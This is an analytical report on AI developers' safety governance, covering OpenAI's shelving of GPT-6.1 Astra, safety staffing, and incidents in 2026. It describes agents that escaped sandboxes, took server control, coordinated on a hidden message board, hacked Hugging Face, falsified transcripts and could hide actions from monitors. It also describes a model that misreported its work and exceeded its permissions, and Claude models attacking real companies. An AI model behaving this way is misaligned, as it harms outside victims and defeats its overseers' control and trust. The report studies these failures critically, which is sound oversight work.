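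The law may also encourage vagueness. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a loose one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond legal requirements. Separating the documents makes the legal requirements clearer, but it could leave the more ambitious promises without legal force.

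### What the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra proves

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The decision is the best public test of whether its procedures can stop a launch. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI held the model back mainly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting back to users.

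According to Mint, the model had improved in another way, as it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had wanted a persistent model that needed little supervision, but this one was also more likely to continue without permission. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

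The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He doubts that the decision was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

It is unclear from the news reports who made the decision, and the public announcement is consistent with three explanations. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against the launch and leadership may have accepted the advice. Jain's team may have applied its own minimum standard. Or executives may have concluded, after a summer of security incidents and political attention, that another misbehaving model would be worse for the company than a delay.

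The framework gave the Safety Advisory Group grounds to object. Deception is not one of the framework's three tracked capabilities, but a model that is High or Critical in any of them needs a report on safeguards against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI can argue in such a report that the model is honest and follows instructions, though GPT-6.1 Astra's test results would have made that hard to argue. But it can also argue that monitoring and restricted permissions will control a model that misbehaves. The framework would have allowed a launch if leadership had accepted that argument.

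A check is working if it can stop a launch that executives want. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only modest evidence of a working check, because nobody has reported a disagreement over the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a working check would have shelved it 90 percent of the time, and that a company relying on its executives' discretion would have done so 50 percent of the time, given how much trouble OpenAI was already in. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of a working check at 64 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.4).

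It is also unclear where "the bar" was and when OpenAI set it. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI may not have had this result when it approved Astra's launch, and the institute's tests may differ from OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI has not publicly explained why Astra passed and the other model failed.

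Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it. Rivals could use the delay to get ahead, and OpenAI's next executives might choose differently. He would instead have governments assess models and decide whether companies may release them. Executives couldn't overrule that check, but it would cover only models headed for release, so it could miss incidents like the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during internal testing.

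OpenAI has since begun to add checks before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved the model, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered launch. If the new wording is deliberate, executives can now choose when to consult the group, which is their main internal challenger.

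## Safety staff: numbers, skills and standing

Someone has to notice that a model is dangerous before a committee can stop its launch. Critics often conclude that AI companies need more safety expertise, which can mean more staff, staff with different training, or more authority for existing staff. A company can supply one without the others. For example, it could hire fifty alignment researchers who have never investigated an accident and give them no say over launch dates.

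### Counting safety staff

The broadest recent count is by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who calls it "a rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4 percent) worked full-time on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

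That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would be less than 6 percent of its staff.

Mentat points out that it is unclear what Olson's total counts as safety work, and another count shows how much the definition matters. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety across the whole field. The estimate includes teams that work full-time on safety research or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and is based partly on each organisation's research agenda and publications. It puts 15 of these people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, though a commenter thought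 DeepMind had more than 40.

Two counts put OpenAI's safety staff at 15 in 2025 and 200 in 2026, but hiring probably explains little of the difference. Someone who blocks requests for help with bioweapons, or tests whether a model can hack, does safety work in the ordinary sense but may never publish safety research. Both counts also miss people who do safety work as part of another job, such as an infrastructure engineer who builds the monitoring for AI agents.

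Older figures need the same care. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, and some later accounts changed this to "more than half". The count came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already left OpenAI and may have missed new hires. The research group Epoch AI warns that a single job listing can lead to one hire, ten or none, so job advertisements can't replace a staff count.

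The percentage of staff who work on safety is a poor measure. If a company with 100 safety staff out of 3,000 hires 2,000 salespeople, the figure drops from 3.3 percent to 2 percent, although its models are no more dangerous than before. Comparing the number of safety staff with the amount of work they have to check would be more useful. In a July 2026 memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. If the number of launches doubles and the safety team stays the same size, the team has half as much time to check each one.

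Safety staff may also be shrinking relative to capabilities staff. The LessWrong post estimates that technical safety staff grew by 21 percent a year, and a commenter guesses that capabilities research grows by 30 to 40 percent. If that guess is right and both rates hold for five years, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by about 40 percent (using 35 percent for capabilities). None of these counts comes from the companies. They are good enough to establish that safety staff are a small minority, but not to rank the companies.

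### What safety engineers from other industries do

Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, was more worried about skills. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that as far as he knows he never met a colleague in three and a half years who had experience of making aircraft fly safely, running reactors without a meltdown or "helping the financial system grow without collapsing". Mowshowitz adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google don't hire such people either.

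Robinson's account is one man's recollection of a company with thousands of employees, but he worked on 12 frontier launches and would probably have met experts from these industries if OpenAI had any working on launch safety. OpenAI's response, as reported in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, does not address hiring. Mowshowitz is not in a position to know whom Google hires.

These experts could do hazard analysis. Engineers name an accident they want to prevent and work backwards through everything that would have to go wrong for it to happen. In a fault tree, a common form of this analysis, they also estimate how likely each failure is. Suppose the accident is an AI agent escaping from a test environment unnoticed. In a given week, there might be a 1 in 10 chance that the agent tries to get out, a 1 in 10 chance that the environment has a hole it can find, and a 1 in 10 chance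 that the monitors miss it. If these are independent, the chance of the accident that week is 1 in 1,000.

For AI agents, these failures may well not be independent. An agent skilled enough to find the hole may also be good at hiding from the monitors. If that raises the chance of a miss from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the chance of the accident rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Nuclear engineers know about linked failures, such as a flood that disables both the main pump and the backup, but an agent, unlike a flood, could deliberately target the second safeguard. Engineers also lack decades of failure records for a model that is three months old, so the first estimate in the tree, the chance that the agent will try to escape at all, may be little better than a guess. The exercise is still useful because it makes staff write down which safeguards they are relying on.

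Incident investigation transfers better to AI. A good investigator reconstructs what happened minute by minute, asks why each decision made sense to the person who took it, and later checks whether anyone carried out the recommendations. Aviation investigators also study near misses, which are far more common than crashes. AI developers have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can rerun the same agent from the same starting point a thousand times. However, a model may behave differently if it detects that the rerun is a test, and the explanations it generates for its actions may not match the real causes.

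Many safety engineers also know how to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI has proposed something similar for its training runs. The main danger is that a safety case becomes paperwork to support a decision already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

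Robinson's three industries aren't equally relevant. Unlike reactors, traders constantly adapt to the rules, so people who have investigated fraud or supervised banks may understand a deceptive model better than a reactor engineer would. But thousands of experts on financial risk failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, which is a reason not to expect too much from such recruits. They would probably be most useful investigating incidents and running the process around test environments and launches. Alignment itself would still need machine learning researchers, and better science than they have now.

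### The Superalignment team

Skilled people also need resources and the authority to use them. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, points out that this was a serious commitment for a company whose main expense was computing power.

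OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, for use over the next four years. The promise was narrower than most retellings suggest. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, that fifth would have been only 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026.

The team apparently did not get even this. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. Without records of who used OpenAI's chips, outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, ten months after founding it.

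Salib, a law professor, concludes that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were delusional, but there are other possibilities. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost, which would have made his position difficult even at a company devoted to safety. That does not explain Leike's complaint about compute. He could have been wrong about how much his research deserved, but OpenAI had named an amount and, according to Fortune, did not provide it.

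Compute is a good test of authority because it is easy to measure and alignment researchers can run few experiments on large models without it. A company that wanted outsiders to believe a promise like this one could publish the share of compute that safety research used each quarter, along with its definition of safety research.

### Who safety staff report to

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then:

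| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, head of the Preparedness team, moves to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaces him |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns and OpenAI breaks up his AGI readiness team |
| Spring 2025 | Candela steps down, several teams share the preparedness work, and the Safety Advisory Group takes over governance |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI hires a new head of preparedness |
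| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, leaves, and the safety teams move under a vice president of research and safety |
| August 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team |

Candela led Preparedness for about eight months and then became what he called an intern on a healthcare project. Obsolete quotes a former senior employee who thought Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another said that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Both sources are anonymous, and the second remark may reflect that person's job more than the company. But if heads of safety change this often, a new one may have to find out again what the last one agreed with the engineers.

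Mia Glaese, previously OpenAI's head of alignment, has been the vice president in charge since July 2026. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reports to her. According to PYMNTS, Chen told Wired that the company wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organisation under a research leader.

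Glaese's background in alignment counts in favour of the arrangement, but she is responsible for both research progress and safety. When the two conflict, she may settle the matter herself, and the executives above her may never hear the argument. Separate managers would each have to make their case to someone else. OpenAI did, however, shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after the merger, and Jain explained the decision in public, so the new reporting lines evidently don't prevent the company from holding a model back.

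Changes on an organisation chart are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Stronger evidence would be who decides safety employees' pay, whether their bonuses depend on launch dates, and how often they have asked for a delay and got one.

### Whether safety-minded people should take these jobs

People who are worried about AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Salib summarized the attractions in 2024, saying that OpenAI had the best models to study, talented colleagues and immense resources, and that an employee there would be well placed to sound the alarm. When Brundage left OpenAI that year, he argued that much depends on the people inside the companies because regulation decides so little about frontier AI.

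Robinson eventually concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. But while at OpenAI, he led the writing of the GPT-6 Astra system card, which Mowshowitz now uses as evidence against the company. If Robinson had refused the job, someone else would have written the card, perhaps less candidly.

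Staff can also put pressure on their employers, who need to keep them. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their employees will decide the companies are "the bad guys". He thinks this pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort put into it. He wants Anthropic's employees to object to a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating privately. By his account, the bill would let the government halt a training run only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single federal court that the danger was imminent, and it would override most state AI laws. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part about state laws, but it had also faced fierce criticism online, so it's hard to say how much its staff contributed to that decision.

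The events of September 2026 are similarly ambiguous. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, workers at several companies urged their executives to pause development. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. The timing suggests the pressure worked, but both men had warned about AI for years, and a company commits to little by agreeing to slow down *if rivals do*.

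Employees can evidently force an AI company to change a decision, but they won't necessarily do so in favor of caution. In the clearest show of staff power so far, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023. Brundage was among the first to sign. Altman returned, and the directors who lost their seats were, in Salib's description, the safety-focused ones.

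Critics of working inside the companies also worry that safety research makes AI more capable. Leike helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The method was meant to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Making models better at following instructions usually makes them easier to sell. The research may still have been worth doing, since a disobedient model is dangerous too, but work done under a "safety" job title doesn't necessarily slow AI development.

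Respected researchers also lend a company credibility. Salib notes that the Superalignment team was supposed to be evidence of OpenAI's sober approach to the dangers. If its leaders really were short of compute, their reputations were making the company look more careful than it was. Safety researchers may also have divided loyalties, because much of their pay is often in shares. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within a year. An employee who warns the public shortly before a listing may reduce the value of their own savings and those of their friends.

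Much of the disagreement depends on whether a company's leaders are open to persuasion. If they are, a resignation removes someone who might have persuaded them, and public criticism may deter other cautious people from applying. If they aren't, the employee mostly contributes skill and reputation to the company. The case for joining also depends on the job. It is strongest for someone who will see raw test results, can delay a launch and may talk to outside evaluators, and weakest for someone whose research will go straight into the product and whose objections go no further than their manager. Candidates can ask about all of this, and about why the last person left, before they accept.

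### AI systems as safety researchers

Companies may be able to get safety work done without hiring many more people. Superalignment originally planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. Anthropic studied its own automated alignment researchers in August 2026.

If such systems become good, outsiders will learn much less from a headcount about how much safety research a company does. Twenty people with a large share of the company's chips could run more experiments than two hundred without those chips. But the human part of the work would limit the gains. Suppose agents could instantly do 80 percent of the work in a project, and people still had to choose the question and check the result. The same staff could then finish at most five times as many projects. If checking the agents' work doubled the time people spent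 on each project, the limit would be two and a half times.

Checking alignment research done by AI would be hard for the same reason that alignment is hard. A model that tended to resist correction could produce slightly flawed research on how to correct it, and a tired reviewer might miss the flaws. A company would therefore still need people who could recognise good alignment research, and perhaps some with an investigator's distrust of neat explanations. Automation would also speed up capabilities research, so safety research would advance faster than capabilities only if executives gave it enough compute. OpenAI's 20 percent promise was meant to secure compute for safety, and it lasted less than a year.

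Automation could also weaken the pressure that Wiblin describes. Executives listen to safety researchers partly because the researchers are hard to replace. If AI agents could do most of the researchers' work, a threat to resign would put less pressure on executives, and fewer people inside the company would be in a position to notice a problem and tell someone about it.

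## Security, test environments and monitoring

Safety staff can't act on dangers they don't know about or withdraw a model that has been stolen. They rely on security for model weights, isolated test environments, monitoring of what models do inside the company, and procedures for reporting incidents. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The companies already had several of the relevant safeguards but had not switched them on.

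### Protecting the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can train away its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
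| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

This scale lets an auditor check claims that would otherwise be as vague as "strong security". A company that claims level 3, for example, has to protect the weights from its own employees, so a good firewall is not enough. The RAND researchers thought level 5 would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

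Besides stopping people from stealing a model, a developer has to guard against the model itself, which runs inside the company's network during testing.

### Sandboxes, monitors and incident reports

Staff run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's code can reach. Sandboxes are hard to seal because many tasks need outside resources, such as software packages, and the model could get out through any service that supplies them. Staff test dangerous capabilities with some safeguards switched off, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

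A model deployed internally needs access to the company's code and data, so the company relies more on monitoring. An automated monitor reads the model's written reasoning and actions, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a newer OpenAI system that also checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to an automated investigator that uses more compute.

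Monitors produce false alarms, and a company has to decide how many it will accept. Suppose it runs 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff get 30 false alarms, and if each takes half an hour to rule out, that is 15 hours of work. If that is too much, the company can make the monitor less sensitive or hire more responders. If it does neither, staff may start to assume that alarms are false.

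Incident reports have to reach someone inside the company who can stop the activity. They also have to reach any victims, who may need to change passwords before the damage spreads. Other developers can use the reports to check for the same fault. The evaluator METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

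California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue over whether the law required a report.

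### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI used to measure its models' abilities. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part.

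The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents on a shared server | Nothing that the report mentions |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, a team noticed the notes and the internet access |
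| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the server | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 4–6 July | They overloaded the server, which failed | Responders found the intrusion, revoked credentials and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | They got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Staff restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
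| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Nothing that the report mentions |
| 19–20 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect them with Hugging Face |

OpenAI allowed three outside investigators to examine part of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used the new message board. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90 percent joined quickly.

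Many of these agents were working on exercises that may have been impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

OpenAI considers attempts to look up solutions online a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on how the agents expected to be scored. The agents had already obtained the hidden codes by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

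Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. The alert that eventually led it to them concerned activity on its own network.

### Safeguards that were missing or late

The most important missing safeguard was monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning. It used them on many frontier training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. When engineers later replayed the attack, the company's newer monitors gave more than a day's warning.

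The agents also lacked the instructions and checks that OpenAI adds to the models its customers use. In later experiments, adding the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, since they would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. Its reason for leaving out an instruction to stay within the exercise is less clear, since that instruction would have made little difference to what the test measured.

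Staff failed to pass on what they had learned. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July server failure did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. But its technical report shows that other responders had identified an improvised message board on 27 June, eight days earlier, and that a team had seen similar activity in May. If the leaders had known about those findings, they would have had much stronger reasons not to restart the tests on 7 July.

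Once OpenAI understood the problem, it also took a long time to stop the model. Staff began disabling ExploitGym almost at once. On 23 July they reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down, but on 29 July they found another copy running. At the time of the August report, OpenAI was still building a tool that could halt a given kind of test across the company.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the missed warnings as the central problem, while CyberScoop reports that OpenAI saw the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. IANS, a security advisory firm, better explains why the attack got as far as it did. OpenAI cannot yet guarantee that a persistent model will stay within bounds, but it could have stopped this test in June.

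The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting something, so an hour could pass between detection and the pause. On 11 July, the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. (UTC) and had posted working credentials on their message board by 5:04. The new rule would have been too slow if the first alert had come with the break-in, but it could have worked if the monitors had detected the agents cooperating the day before.

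Monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. Both claims could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators read, but OpenAI would need to demonstrate this. The agents made little effort to change their written reasoning, which is some reassurance for a company that relies on reading it.

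### Anthropic and the contractor's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, affecting three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of its test environment. Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run such tests, had set up the environment, and a misunderstanding with Anthropic left it connected. Both companies believed it was sealed. Anthropic had told Claude in writing that it had no internet access, so the models mostly treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise.

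- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into a company's application but stopped after working out that the target was real.

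Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The false instruction supports this view, but in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 continued the attack after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

Anthropic's organisational failure was more basic than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws in other companies' software, but someone at Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection by testing it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs during the tests or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. None of these steps required new research. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

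Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all hacking tests that day, identified the incidents the next day and told Irregular and the victims on 27 July.

Meta and Google also had cases that ran through Irregular. Developers can secure their own buildings and servers very well and still depend on a contractor's configuration, and a contractor that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake at each. The American laws on frontier developers do not directly cover a firm that only builds tests, because it has not trained a frontier model. Developers would therefore have to require safeguards by contract, such as proof of isolation before each test and a live copy of the logs.

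### The pauses that followed

After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training runs stayed on hold longer while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the largest on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. The company now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

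An automated OECD summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), reports that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training. Anthropic's own update of 31 August describes a narrower measure, a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The company also reassigned about 150 engineers in response.

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

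During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, and the company fixed the flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company now uses for training and testing. The company says its agents found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a route that a determined agent could exploit with more effort.

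METR and Redwood Research announced further weaknesses on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

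The pauses delayed both companies' work, so they are better evidence of concern than a public statement would be. Outsiders can tell little from the length of the pauses about whether they were long enough. To judge that, they would need to know what OpenAI had decided must be true before training could restart, whether it decided this before or after seeing the test results, and how long the September model was on the internet before anyone noticed. The alert that exposed the Hugging Face break-in came eight days after it happened. If someone noticed the September model within minutes, monitoring has improved greatly, even though containment failed again.

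### Infrastructure, culture or haste

The problem is infrastructure if a company lacked tools it needed, or did not know that it needed them. It is culture if staff had the tools and the warnings but didn't treat the danger as important, and haste if they took the danger seriously but put a deadline first. More than one of these can be true, and the remedies differ. A company can buy better sandboxes in a few months, but they won't help if on-call staff leave a compromised test running.

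The agents' use of unknown software flaws supports the first explanation. Anthropic also failed to monitor its hacking tests in real time, which supports it too, because most outside reviewers think Anthropic has better safety practices than OpenAI. Both companies seem to have made the mistake of treating a test as low-risk because everything in it was supposed to be fictional. The lack of real-time monitoring is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to OpenAI's culture.

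The decision of 27 June is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had detected the problem and knew which test was causing it. The people on call may have been careless, or they may have followed rules written for human hackers that didn't cover a misbehaving agent. OpenAI's plan to define when staff must escalate such behaviour, and who may stop it, suggests that the rules were at least unclear, which would be a failure of management more than of attitude.

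The best evidence of haste is that executives put the release schedule first when two employees warned them about monitoring. The restart on 7 July is weaker evidence. It came two days after responders found that agents had taken control of a server, but the responders had fixed the flaws they knew about and may have thought the problem was over.

OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this. If nobody proposed extending the monitors to hacking tests, the company probably overlooked the danger. If someone proposed it and managers put it off because of the chips it would need or a launch date, haste is the better explanation. If the proposal went unanswered, the better explanation is culture. The records from 27 June would also show whether the people on call asked to stop the test and were refused, or never considered stopping it.

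Outsiders have not seen these records. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period begins after the decision to leave the test running in June, and the investigators' terms also excluded OpenAI's response. Most of what is public about the missed alerts therefore comes from OpenAI. Its account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but it gives few reasons for the decisions.

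The new monitoring system should produce better evidence, because it will now time the response to every severe alert. If staff take longer to pause a test in the weeks before a launch than at other times, the schedule is still affecting their decisions.

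## How outsiders inspect and press the companies

Outsiders have several ways to find out whether anyone at OpenAI proposed monitoring the hacking tests. They can read what the company publishes, but a system card describes a model and is unlikely to mention an idea that a manager rejected. An auditor could ask for the internal records if the company had agreed to an audit that covered them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, might hear about a proposal from the engineer who made it. A court can order the company to hand over the records.

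California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit may give the state access to internal documents and sworn testimony from staff, because each side can normally demand these from the other. But lawsuits take years, many settle before trial, and they mostly uncover failures that have already happened, while quicker ways to inspect a company depend on its consent.

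### Auditing a company as well as its models

Brundage and colleagues proposed the most detailed plan for such inspections in January 2026. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts are necessary, because a developer that claims very little could pass the first without meeting the standards.

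The auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. It missed only incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

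Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because an accurate finding about one part of it can be misleading about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and overlooks a riskier system. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of its products would have missed them.
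- The company changes the settings after the audit. The same weights can become more dangerous with a new tool or a looser filter.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model might refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with it when a user splits the work between several.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves its weights easy to steal.

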